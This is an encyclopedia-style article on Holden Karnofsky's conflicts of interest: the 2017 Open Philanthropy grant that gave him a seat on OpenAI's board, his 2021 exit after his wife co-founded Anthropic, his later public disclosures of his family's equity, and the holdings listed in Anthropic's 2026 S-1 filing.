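# Holden Karnofsky's Conflict of Interest over Anthropic: His Exit from OpenAI's Board and His Public Disclosures

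## The 2017 grant record: what Open Philanthropy paid for and which ties it disclosed

Holden Karnofsky is an American grantmaker and AI safety researcher who sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021. He took the seat as part of a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation he had co-founded and was running as executive director. He left after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company. He has worked at Anthropic since January 2025.

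A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest or close relationship could bias a decision they make for others. A director whose spouse works at a competitor has a conflict even if the director votes fairly every time. Common remedies are disclosure and recusal, which means staying out of a particular decision while keeping one's post. If those aren't enough, the person can give up the post or the financial stake.

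Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made risks from advanced AI one of its causes well before the OpenAI grant.

In early 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit research laboratory a little over a year old. Its leaders realised around then they would need billions of dollars for computing, according to a timeline from OpenAI (2024). OpenAI later added a for-profit business, and by December 2025 the non-profit's stake in that business was worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

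Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dates from 2021. Its co-founders include Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, who had both worked at OpenAI. It became a publicly traded company in November 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

Anthropic did not exist when Open Philanthropy made the grant. The personal ties Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 were to OpenAI, the grant recipient, and raised a concern about favouritism towards OpenAI. Karnofsky's later conflict was different because he was an OpenAI director with close family at a competitor.

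### What the $30 million was for

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) published a page explaining its recommendation to give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. The money was general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety work or any other particular project. Karnofsky would join the board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

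Karnofsky told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2018) that the board seat belonged to Open Philanthropy and that he was currently filling it. He therefore had two roles that a conflict of interest could affect, because he ran the organisation giving the grant and helped govern the one receiving it.

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. It wrote on the grant page that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but OpenAI had other significant sources of money and needed billions, so $10 million a year would not make much difference.

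Open Philanthropy sought the partnership because it wanted to get close to laboratories that were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and that had the research talent to advance the field. It saw two good candidates, OpenAI and DeepMind. It expected such laboratories to determine whether researchers saw safety as a respectable career, and to shape policy discussions if transformative AI looked close. It also doubted its ability to plan ten or more years ahead, and thought a place inside a leading laboratory would prepare it for surprises better than betting on any single line of research. Karnofsky explained to 80,000 Hours that most industry laboratories had little use for a philanthropist's money. OpenAI was the exception because it was a non-profit.

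Open Philanthropy valued influence over OpenAI partly because the two organisations had started from different assumptions. OpenAI had launched with an emphasis on distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might be right, or might be dangerous if some breakthroughs needed to stay secure. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected that more could arise.

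Open Philanthropy also devoted a section of the page to explaining the size of the OpenAI grant. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on risk reduction. The grant was eight times the $3.75 million over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended in October 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit devoted to AI safety, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

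For follow-up, Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and set out these questions:

- Had the partnership produced concrete differences in OpenAI's activities, or changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How far did the two organisations agree on the main issues about AI risk?

Open Philanthropy would conduct a more thorough review at the end of the three years, with a separate test for renewal. It would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one.

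The "and/or" makes this a looser test than the rationale suggests. Open Philanthropy justified the grant by the influence it expected to gain, but it could renew without finding that it had gained any, as long as OpenAI seemed to be doing well. Karnofsky said in 2018 that Open Philanthropy would be happy to continue if OpenAI was on track to do everything it could for safety, and that it did not care how much of the credit was its own. That is a sensible attitude for a donor who cares about outcomes, but it does not help much in working out what the board seat achieved.

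### The ties on the page, and the missing account of recusal

Open Philanthropy disclosed personal ties between its own people and OpenAI in two sentences of relationship disclosures near the end of the grant page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Dario's sister Daniela.

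The couple married in August 2017. Daniela Amodei later became OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, which made the family tie to the grantee closer while Karnofsky was on the board. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in 2026 and explained the move in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026).

As disclosure this was fairly candid. Anyone who read to the end of the page in 2017 could learn that the incoming director shared a home with two of the grantee's researchers and was about to marry into the family of one of them. Readers who went to the funders instead would have missed it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, posted its own record of the grant with the same terms and the same "hinges on" rationale, and left the disclosures out. (Open Philanthropy also changed its policy on such disclosures in 2017.)

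Open Philanthropy did not say whether Karnofsky, Amodei or Christiano took part in the grant decision or recused themselves. An organisation can keep a conflicted executive out of a decision without mentioning it in a public summary, so the omission does not show that no one was recused.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it had discussed the grant with its technical advisors, and that it had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best-placed laboratories based "in large part" on those advisors' views. Two of the advisors worked at OpenAI, and readers cannot tell whether Open Philanthropy consulted them or only the others.

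Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that he and Tuna were Open Philanthropy's grant approvers. If that was also true in March 2017, he would ordinarily have been one of the two people approving the OpenAI grant when he was about to join OpenAI's board, though Tuna could have approved it alone. Open Philanthropy did not name the approver or the staff member who investigated the grant, whereas its MIRI page named the investigator, Nick Beckstead. Naming the OpenAI investigator would have helped only a little, since the staff ultimately answered to Karnofsky.

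Elsewhere on the page, Open Philanthropy also cites the ties as a point in the grant's favour. It expected that existing informal relationships between the two staffs, along with offices in the same city, would help the organisations talk productively. This could well be true, since people who trust each other exchange information more freely, and access was the point of the partnership. But the same closeness can lead a funder to overrate a grantee, and Open Philanthropy did not discuss that risk on the page.

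At this stage, any bias in Karnofsky's judgment probably came more from loyalty to people close to him than from money. OpenAI paid Dario Amodei and Christiano, but it was a non-profit, so neither Karnofsky nor his housemates could own shares in it.

### What the seat was worth

The best-developed public criticism in 2017, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), focused on what OpenAI gained from the grant more than on the household. Some people had called the seat a bargain because $30 million was only about 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had promised. Hoffman argued that if the sum hardly mattered to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public backing. On this view, the two organisations were validating each other and the donation was mostly ceremony. Hoffman feared that a donor arriving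 a year later would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take that as an endorsement.

Commenters on the post objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and its pick of researchers, so it was not clear why it needed anyone's endorsement. They added that OpenAI's billion dollars had only been promised, so $30 million might have been a large share of the cash available. Hoffman replied that this second point only replaced one problem with another. If the money was significant, then Open Philanthropy was materially scaling up an organisation that, in Hoffman's opinion, was increasing AI risk.

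The grant page partly supports the endorsement theory. Open Philanthropy did expect a reputational benefit, but for safety research, which it thought would look more legitimate through association with a top laboratory. Hoffman infers from the amount paid that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's validation in return. This is plausible, but neither side published anything that would confirm it.

Moskovitz later answered a stronger complaint, that the grant had helped bring OpenAI into existence and so sped up AI development. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at effectively zero. He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round before 2019 and created its for-profit arm sooner, or that its first donors would have given more. He recalled that Karnofsky, as a board member, had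 made room to discuss safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them.

Moskovitz is surely right on the narrow point, since OpenAI had been operating for more than a year before the grant. That doesn't answer the more careful objection that $30 million gave OpenAI extra time and let it avoid worse terms elsewhere. Critics asked him why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it could get funding on better terms. He answered that young organisations routinely give seats to major backers, and that Sam Altman, an OpenAI co-founder, had been inviting Open Philanthropy in, not pleading for money. This fits with OpenAI having made the first approach. Still, Moskovitz's account isn't an independent check, because he supplied much of the money and drew partly on Karnofsky's recollections.

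Karnofsky has defended the grant in similar terms but given few specifics. In 2018 he declined to separate his own contribution from what OpenAI had done, saying that a director is part of the organisation and should not recount its internal conversations. He did say there had been "plenty of disagreements" about what a commitment to safety meant. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 he granted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but rejected the idea that OpenAI had been a negative force. He said much of the grant's purpose was "getting to be part of their early decision making", and he thought there had been benefits.

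Outsiders can't test any of this because they don't know what Karnofsky argued for in board meetings or whether the other directors would have decided differently without him. Moskovitz conceded that this kind of influence is hard to establish for any board. Confidentiality makes it harder. By one secondhand account, an Open Philanthropy employee credited the seat with positive changes but could not describe them because of a non-disclosure agreement. Open Philanthropy's planned reviews might settle some of it, but it did not promise on the grant page to publish them.

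The board was small enough for one director to matter. In February 2018 OpenAI (2018) listed four members: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Altman and Karnofsky. The same announcement said that Elon Musk, another co-founder, was leaving the board. Musk's car company, Tesla, was becoming more focused on AI, and OpenAI said his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict". So three years before Karnofsky left, OpenAI had treated a director's interest in another company's AI work as a reason to leave, even when the conflict was still only potential.

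## Reports and board records: when and why he left OpenAI's board

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board sometime in 2021. OpenAI did not announce his departure or give a reason for it, though it had done both when Musk left the board in 2018. Finding a more precise date requires piecing together announcements about other people, tax returns and old versions of OpenAI's website.

### Dating the exit

OpenAI announced in its December 2020 *Organizational update* that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving and that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. That date is reliable because it comes from his employer at the time. Daniela Amodei left in the same period, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025).

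Sources usually date Anthropic's founding to January 2021. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Anthropic*, gives May 2021, but that looks like the month the company announced itself publicly. Daniela Amodei announced it on 28 May as "what we've been working on this year", so the work had started earlier.

Meanwhile, OpenAI (2021) announced on 3 May that Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, had joined the board. On 8 September, OpenAI (2021) announced the appointment of Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These announcements are good evidence that Hurd and Toner joined, but they don't show when or why Karnofsky left, since OpenAI did not mention him or a vacancy when it appointed Toner.

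OpenAI's tax returns, available through ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, list Karnofsky as a director for every year from 2017 to 2021 but not for 2022. Each return lists anyone who served at any time in the year, so the returns can establish only that he was a director for some part of 2021. OpenAI noted the day of Musk's resignation next to his name on the 2018 return, but added no such note for Karnofsky on the 2021 return. Hurd, who joined in May 2021, received about two thirds of what fellow director Shivon Zilis did that year, as one would expect for a partial year, but Karnofsky was unpaid, so pay can't indicate when he left.

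Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, written the day after the board fired Altman in November 2023, gives the most detailed reconstruction. Loeber used archived web pages and tax returns to place Karnofsky's exit in "Fall 2021". Between October and November, OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from the board list on its website and added Toner's.

The website doesn't reliably show when directors joined or left, though. Toner's name went up at least three weeks after her appointment, so Karnofsky's may have come down late too. Loeber found that in March 2019, OpenAI named Zilis as a director in a blog post while its new homepage still showed a different director, Sue Yoon, instead of Zilis. But an earlier version of the 2021 list included both Hurd and Karnofsky, so somebody at OpenAI edited the list after 3 May and left Karnofsky's name in place. He was probably still a director then.

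If Anthropic began in January and Karnofsky stayed until at least May, he sat on OpenAI's board for about four months while his wife was building a competitor. If he left when Toner arrived, the overlap was about eight months, and if the website was up to date, it was nine or ten. The tax returns alone are consistent with anything from almost no overlap to nearly a year. Eight months seems most likely, but that estimate assumes Toner directly replaced him.

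OpenAI may not have seen Anthropic as a rival at first. In a December 2020 statement reproduced in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, Altman wished Amodei and his co-founders well and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". Moskovitz then invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, according to EA Forum. Open Philanthropy's main funder therefore had his own stake in the company Karnofsky's wife was helping to run.

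How Karnofsky handled the conflict during those months is unknown, including whether or how often he recused himself. In its 2021 tax return, OpenAI wrote only that it enforced its conflict-of-interest policy by having the Secretary remind directors and officers of it once a year and answer their questions. Individual recusals would normally be recorded in board minutes, not in a tax return.

### Where the stated reason comes from

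Later accounts tend to say that Karnofsky "cited a potential conflict of interest". Forum posts quote the phrase from a press report, which credits Loeber in the same passage for a guess about Toner. Loeber's timeline uses nearly the same wording, saying that Karnofsky resigned "citing a potential conflict" because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. Loeber linked a source for the change to the website but none for the reason. These sources therefore trace the claim back only to Loeber, who was working from archives and filings in November 2023, two years after the event.

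One other source, a forum commenter, thought they remembered Karnofsky saying in an informal discussion that he had to give up the seat because of the Anthropic conflict. This is hearsay, and the commenter did not know the couple's circumstances well, since they referred to Daniela Amodei as his fiancée years after the wedding. However, the account may be independent of Loeber.

Professional reporters were more careful. The Wall Street Journal interviewed Toner in December 2023, and the interview is also available from Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. The Journal wrote that she succeeded Karnofsky "after he stepped down", and in the next sentence that his wife had co-founded Anthropic, but it did not say that he left for that reason. Mathews and Goldman gave his years on the board but no reason for his leaving.

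Some of the witnesses in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had served on the board with Karnofsky, including Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined in November 2018. Piedmont Exedra reported her testimony about her early optimism over OpenAI's non-profit structure, which does not bear on Karnofsky's exit.

The conflict is still probably the right explanation. The timing fits, OpenAI had given a similar reason for Musk's departure, and Karnofsky had a serious conflict whether or not he cited it. But neither he nor OpenAI is known to have made a first-hand statement in 2021, so outsiders can't tell whether he offered to go or the other directors asked him to. That difference also mattered in the case of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who left the board in early 2023 citing potential conflicts. A reader's note under Loeber's timeline points to a Semafor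 report that Altman had forced Hoffman out.

### Whether the seat had simply run its course

Another possible explanation is that the seat came with a three-year grant and the three years were up. Karnofsky gave this some support in Patel's 2023 podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, when he said that part of the grant was "getting a board seat for Open Philanthropy for a few years". He did not mention the conflict when discussing the grant there.

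The dates fit a fixed term badly. Three years from March 2017 takes us to March 2020, and Karnofsky was still a director in 2021, at least nine months later and probably more like eighteen. OpenAI's rules did not give the seat an expiry date either. Under the bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the sitting directors elected all directors every year by majority vote. Each then served until a successor took over, or until death, resignation or removal. No seat belonged to a donor. (OpenAI must have amended these bylaws later, since they capped the board at seven and it had nine listed members by mid-2021. The election rules may have changed too.)

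Both explanations may be partly right. Once the grant period was over, Open Philanthropy had less of a claim on the seat, and Karnofsky may have felt that he had done what he came to do, which would have made it easier to leave. But of the two, only the conflict of interest over Anthropic explains why he stayed through 2020 and left in 2021.

### Why recusal suited one conflict better than the other

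While his wife and her brother worked at OpenAI, the risk was that Karnofsky would be lenient with its management for their sake or favour them over other staff.

Recusal can deal with much of this, because the difficult decisions are mostly easy to identify. A board can leave a director out when it sets his wife's pay or considers promoting her. OpenAI had a similar procedure by 2021 at the latest. It stated in that year's return that a committee of disinterested directors determined the pay of top management and key employees. On most other business, a director with family at the company still wants it to do well.

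Even then, recusing himself from everything his wife worked on at OpenAI would have kept Karnofsky out of much of his own job, because her work included safety, which he was on the board partly to oversee.

Karnofsky also had an obvious reason to step aside on at least one matter. *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a New York Times article quoted by Willison, reported that the senior scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out, and that they left after failing. The newspaper attributed this to three people familiar with the attempt and dated the departure to 2021, though OpenAI had announced it in December 2020. The description fits Dario Amodei, and Karnofsky was a director throughout that period. Karnofsky's part in the board's response, if he had one, is unknown.

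Once the Amodeis were running a competitor, many more subjects posed a conflict for Karnofsky. OpenAI's board could hardly discuss research plans, fundraising, computing power or release dates without revealing information useful to Anthropic. Even if Karnofsky had left the room for a vote, he could have learned the plan from the papers beforehand. He would then have had to keep it from his wife, and OpenAI would have had to trust that he did. He could also have harmed OpenAI without leaking anything, for instance by sincerely arguing for a slower release that happened to help Anthropic.

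Corporate governance specialists made a similar point about other technology directors in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023). Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School said that directors usually disclose a conflict and then recuse themselves. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors doubted that this could work for directors with ties to AI rivals, because "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy." Those directors had business roles or investments of their own at the competing firms. Karnofsky's link was through his marriage, but recusal would likewise not have changed what he already knew.

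Some people in the industry think a director with a competing interest doesn't always have to leave. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, told Meyer that companies there often want directors who know the sector deeply, and have to decide whether they trust the person not to misuse what they learn. OpenAI kept Adam D'Angelo on its board although his company, Quora, had a chatbot called Poe. Altman wrote that D'Angelo had recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave if the board thought it necessary. However, Quora was a customer as well as a competitor, because Poe ran partly on OpenAI's models, while Anthropic was building models to compete with OpenAI's.

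Zilis is a closer parallel, and her case shows why boards worry about information reaching outsiders. She was close to Musk, and after he left the board she asked him whether she should "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing". He told her to, according to Local News Matters' (2026) account of her testimony. She later joined the board. OpenAI alleged that while she was a director she knew of Musk's plan for a competing company before the public did, as reported in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. She texted a friend that she had to resign because of Musk's "effort". No such evidence has emerged about Karnofsky.

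It is also unclear how much he would have learned by staying. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Toner testified that management routinely left directors uninformed and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. If the board was equally uninformed in 2021, Karnofsky had less confidential information to protect. But having a director married to a competitor would have given management a defensible reason to tell the board even less.

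### Toner's appointment and the complaint about a lost seat

Some people who think the 2017 grant was a good idea believe the mistake came later, when safety-minded funders gave up their seat on OpenAI's board with little resistance. In their view, a board seat at what became the leading AI company was one of the most valuable things those funders had.

Critics' main reply to this is Toner's appointment. She had worked under Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, and when she joined the board, Altman praised her "emphasis on safety". To them, the seat seemed to have passed from one ally to another.

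OpenAI's announcement documents Helen Toner's appointment and her earlier work at Open Philanthropy, and the Journal described her as Karnofsky's successor. That he chose her is an inference. Loeber wrote that "it seems" he did, because they had a shared history and his seat appeared to be permanent. The second reason is weak, given the bylaws. The press report that drew on the timeline said that Loeber "speculates" that Karnofsky might have endorsed her, and a forum user who quoted the report then wrote, without the hedge, that he had. He could well have recommended her, but under the 2016 bylaws he could not have appointed her alone, because she needed the votes of a majority of the sitting directors.

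Open Philanthropy could perhaps have pressed for one of its current employees instead, but the conflict would have remained, because the employee would have worked for an organisation that Karnofsky still helped lead and that depended on money from Moskovitz, by then an Anthropic investor. A former employee was further removed from the conflict. Loeber still saw "a hint of corporate conflict" in the arrangement, noting that Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the Center for the Governance of AI, which got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

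Toner kept the seat for two years. In November 2023 she was one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, and she resigned as part of the deal that brought him back. So the influence that critics regret losing was mostly lost in 2023, not when Karnofsky left. They can reply that he had more experience on the board and might have handled Altman better. But if he had stayed and voted to fire Altman while married to Anthropic's president, few people would have believed that the conflict played no part.

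## Karnofsky's own statements and Anthropic's filing: what was disclosed about the money

After leaving OpenAI's board, Karnofsky no longer served a competitor of his wife's company, but his family still had a financial interest in AI companies. He was still helping to run Open Philanthropy and was writing in public about how AI companies should behave. In 2022 and 2023 he disclosed the family's interest several times, in varying detail, but declined to say how large it was. The number of shares was disclosed in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public.

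### What he told readers of his blog

Karnofsky launched his blog, Cold Takes, in July 2021. Its earliest known disclosure dates from 5 January 2022, though an earlier post could contain another. In *AI alignment research links*, Karnofsky recommended two pieces of Anthropic's research and called the company "an AI lab that my wife Daniela co-founded". He added that he had read the papers in the post partly because of personal connections to the organisations behind them. He ranked one Anthropic series, on what happens inside a neural network, among the most important work in AI research. He disclosed the marriage alongside this praise, where readers needed to know about it, but did not mention equity, though many readers would have guessed that a co-founder had some.

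The fullest disclosure on the blog is in *What AI companies can do today to help* (Karnofsky, 2023), a post from 20 February 2023 that advised leading AI companies on safety research, security, publicity and governance. In the first footnote, Karnofsky wrote that his wife "works at one such company (Anthropic)", had previously worked at OpenAI, and "has equity in both". He repeated the disclosure about OpenAI further down, where he linked to the company as an example of a for-profit controlled by a non-profit.

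The footnote gave more detail about money than the 2022 post but less about his wife's job. She was Anthropic's president and a co-founder, but a reader who saw only the footnote could have taken her for an ordinary employee with some stock.

The OpenAI equity also suggests that Karnofsky's household acquired a financial interest in OpenAI while he was on its board, in addition to the personal ties that Open Philanthropy had disclosed at the start. OpenAI had no shares in 2017, when his term began. His wife, Daniela Amodei, left the company around the end of 2020, so she presumably received her equity as an employee while he was a director.

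Because the family owned part of both Anthropic and OpenAI, it had less reason to want Anthropic to beat OpenAI, but more reason to want the leading AI companies to prosper as a group. Karnofsky's post was about those companies, and some of his advice went against this interest. He thought the world would be better off if transformative AI took longer to arrive, and he wanted companies to put out fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers. He also told them they needed to keep raising money and stay at the cutting edge, which an investor would also want.

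### The forum exchange of February and March 2023

Three days later Karnofsky announced a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) said he would start by exploring safety standards for AI companies. These would commit a company not to build or release a system that tests had shown to be too risky. Companies would enforce the standards on themselves at first, and governments might enforce them later.

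A forum user called Ofer replied the next morning, pointing to the equity disclosure on the blog and noting that OpenAI had made both Daniela Amodei and her brother vice presidents after Karnofsky joined its board. Ofer also noted that Open Philanthropy, under Karnofsky's leadership, had decided in 2017 to stop publishing most relationship disclosures. Ofer asked how Karnofsky intended to handle conflicts of interest from then on and how open he would be about them.

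Ofer worried that the standards project could easily result in self-regulation designed mainly to look helpful, so that governments would leave AI companies alone. Someone with a stake in those companies might go along with this without being dishonest, Ofer argued, because conflicts of interest work mostly through "biases and self-deception". Another user, CuriousEA, then asked whether any of the shares were legally pledged for donation and, if so, what proportion.

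Karnofsky answered on 22 March, two weeks into his leave. He stated his wife's position at Anthropic in full and said that 80% of her equity in the company was "(not legally bindingly) pledged for donation". None of her OpenAI equity was pledged. He wrote that she might pledge more if there were a "tangible compelling reason to do so".

Karnofsky said he regularly began meetings by disclosing the conflict if he wasn't sure the other person knew about it, and that he had often mentioned it on Cold Takes. He would also discuss what it meant for any formal role he might take. He might only advise on standards, with no formal powers, or he might decide that the conflict ruled out standards work altogether and turn to one of his other ideas. For the moment he was exploring options and giving non-binding advice, which he thought was appropriate. He expected much of the advice on standards to come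 from employees of AI companies, whose conflict he considered more direct than his but not a reason to exclude them.

The literal answer to CuriousEA's question was that she had legally pledged nothing. Many people keep promises that are not legally binding, and 80% is a large share to promise. But Karnofsky did not say who would receive the money or when, so outsiders could not track the pledge's progress.

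Karnofsky's comparison with company employees is only partly convincing. Unlike him, employees have a direct duty to the company. But a co-founder's stake is usually far larger than an ordinary employee's, so his household probably had more money at risk than most of the employees he had in mind. People also discount what a company's staff say about regulating it. They were less likely to discount a philanthropist's views unless they knew who his wife was, so it mattered that he made a habit of telling them.

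That habit does not resolve Ofer's main worry. A disclosure at the start of a meeting helps the other person to be sceptical, but it does not help the speaker notice his own bias. Keeping to an advisory role would do more, because somebody without the conflict would then make the decisions. Karnofsky raised this as a possibility in March 2023 but did not commit to it.

### The edited post and the argument over size

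On 6 June 2023, Karnofsky published the post he later edited, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023). It described four kinds of work that could reduce the danger from AI: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and successful but careful AI companies. He put a conflict-of-interest notice at the top of the section on companies.

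It was the right part to choose, because Anthropic's supporters say much the same about Anthropic as he said there about AI companies in general. He argued that a company could do a lot of good if it kept up reasonably well with its competitors and cared much more than they did about alignment. It could earn money to pay for safety work, develop practices for others to copy, and give safety-minded people experience and credibility. Karnofsky acknowledged that many of his readers assumed such companies did net harm, and he called helping them the "trickiest and highest-downside intervention" on his list.

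In the original version of the notice, Karnofsky said that his wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic, and asked readers not to "assume things about my takes on specific AI labs due to this". He added in a footnote that they would still be married if he disagreed sharply with Anthropic's strategy, and that he rarely shared his views on particular companies in public. He left out the equity in both companies, which he had disclosed on his blog less than four months earlier.

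A user called Sol3:2 found this amazing and asked how much of Anthropic Daniela and her brother each owned. Sol3:2 wrote that being in line to become "billionaires many times over" would certainly affect their own views. Another user, finnhambly, thought the notice seemed to dismiss the problem, as if Karnofsky were claiming to be able to judge AI companies neutrally. blueberry defended him, arguing that an author who discloses a conflict shows awareness of possible bias and invites readers to judge the argument on its merits, so critics should point to actual bias in the text. Rebecca later replied that disclosures usually have the opposite purpose, which is to alert readers to possible bias so that they can look for it.

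Rebecca's account is closer to how disclosure normally works. Readers can check an argument whose steps are all on the page without knowing anything about the author, but the case for careful AI companies depends heavily on judgments they can't check. Karnofsky wrote that anyone helping a company stay in the race had better judge its leaders well, and that he saw no failsafe way to do so. When an author asks readers to trust such judgments, they have good reason to ask about his interests.

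Karnofsky replied on 10 June. He apologised for seeming to dismiss the conflict and said he had not meant to claim that it had no effect on his views. He had wanted to stop people from inferring from his marriage to Daniela that he agreed with Anthropic on some issue or endorsed taking a job there. He said people had drawn such conclusions before and had been wrong more than once.

He also edited the notice to say that his wife "owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI" and that this "may affect my views", though he did not think it safe to infer particular opinions from it. He explained that he had expected readers to assume she owned Anthropic equity, and that he should have mentioned the OpenAI equity from the start. He did not plan to disclose the exact amount, because he thought readers had enough context for his writing without it.

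Sol3:2 strongly disagreed. If the family stood to gain only a billion dollars or two even when Anthropic did very well, Sol3:2 would not expect the money to influence Karnofsky much, because he already helped direct far larger sums at Open Philanthropy. Sol3:2 would expect more influence from tens of billions. As a comparison, Sol3:2 said that Jaan Tallinn, a donor with roughly a billion dollars, could do some impressive things if he spent it carefully, while Moskovitz could fund a whole movement across several countries. Sol3:2 added that money is power "even if - especially if! - you plan to give it away". Karnofsky did not answer this in the thread.

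He had a reasonable case, since readers could tell from "significant equity" which way any bias was likely to run, and a dollar figure would soon have been out of date. Anthropic was worth $60 billion in February 2025, according to Mathews and Goldman, and the funding round of spring 2026 valued it at roughly $1 trillion. But a percentage would have stayed accurate for longer and let readers calculate the value of the stake themselves. Karnofsky was also unusually well placed to see that the stake might become enormous. He had written in February 2023 that transformative AI might arrive within the decade, and a company that helped to build it would presumably be worth a great deal.

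On the whole, Sol3:2 made the stronger argument. "Significant" could describe ten million dollars or ten billion, and most people would treat those two conflicts very differently. Karnofsky also left the 80% pledge out of the edited notice, although it was the fact most likely to reassure readers and he had already made it public in a comment under another post.

Forum users raised the equity again in 2024, this time asking about selling it. In 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* stated that his wife's position gave him a large financial stake in Anthropic's success. By then he worked there himself. In August 2026, Cold Takes' *About (+highlights)* still introduced him as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and did not mention Anthropic. This looks like neglect, since Karnofsky had stopped giving the blog priority.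 Even so, someone who found his old advice to AI companies there in 2026 would have learned about his wife's job from the footnotes but would not have learned about his own from the About page.

### What the S-1 added

A company must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October 2026. Securities law requires the form to list the holdings of directors and top executives, so Anthropic had to disclose the figure that Karnofsky had declined to give in 2023.

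Daniela Amodei's entry is 241,408,940 shares as of 30 September 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported from the filing. This is a count of beneficial ownership, which covers the shares a person controls or can acquire within 60 days and can include a spouse's. Her total includes about 264,500 stock options and restricted stock units that belong to her husband. (An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once certain conditions are met, usually a period of employment.)

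Anthropic left the offering price blank in the October filing, so a valuation based on that filing needs a price from another source. Lichtenberg used the latest private funding round, in which investors paid about $589 for each preferred share. After Anthropic split its common stock ten for one in September, each of those preferred shares converted into ten common shares, so the price was equivalent to $58.90 per common share. Lichtenberg also gave values for a $2 trillion company, a figure that comes from Wall Street estimates and does not appear in the prospectus. That is roughly $118 a share, based on Lichtenberg's estimate of about 16.9 billion total shares.

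| Holding | Shares | At $58.90 | At a $2 trillion valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei's whole entry | 241,408,940 | $14.2 billion | $28.5 billion |
| The 20% left if the pledge covers all of it | 48,281,788 | $2.8 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Her husband's part, before exercise prices | about 264,500 | up to $15.6 million | up to $31.2 million |

These are rough values. Investors in the private round bought preferred shares, which carry rights that common shares lack, so $58.90 may be somewhat too high for her shares. Exercise prices hardly affect her total, because her entry includes only about 2.2 million options of her own. Even if every option in the entry were worthless, the rest would be worth about $14.1 billion.

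The $2.8 billion figure depends on what the pledge covers. In March 2023, Karnofsky described it as 80% of her Anthropic equity but did not say whether it included equity she might receive later. It is very unlikely to have covered his own equity, since he did not yet work there. If the pledge excludes all the options and stock units in the entry, she would keep about $3.0 billion, only slightly more.

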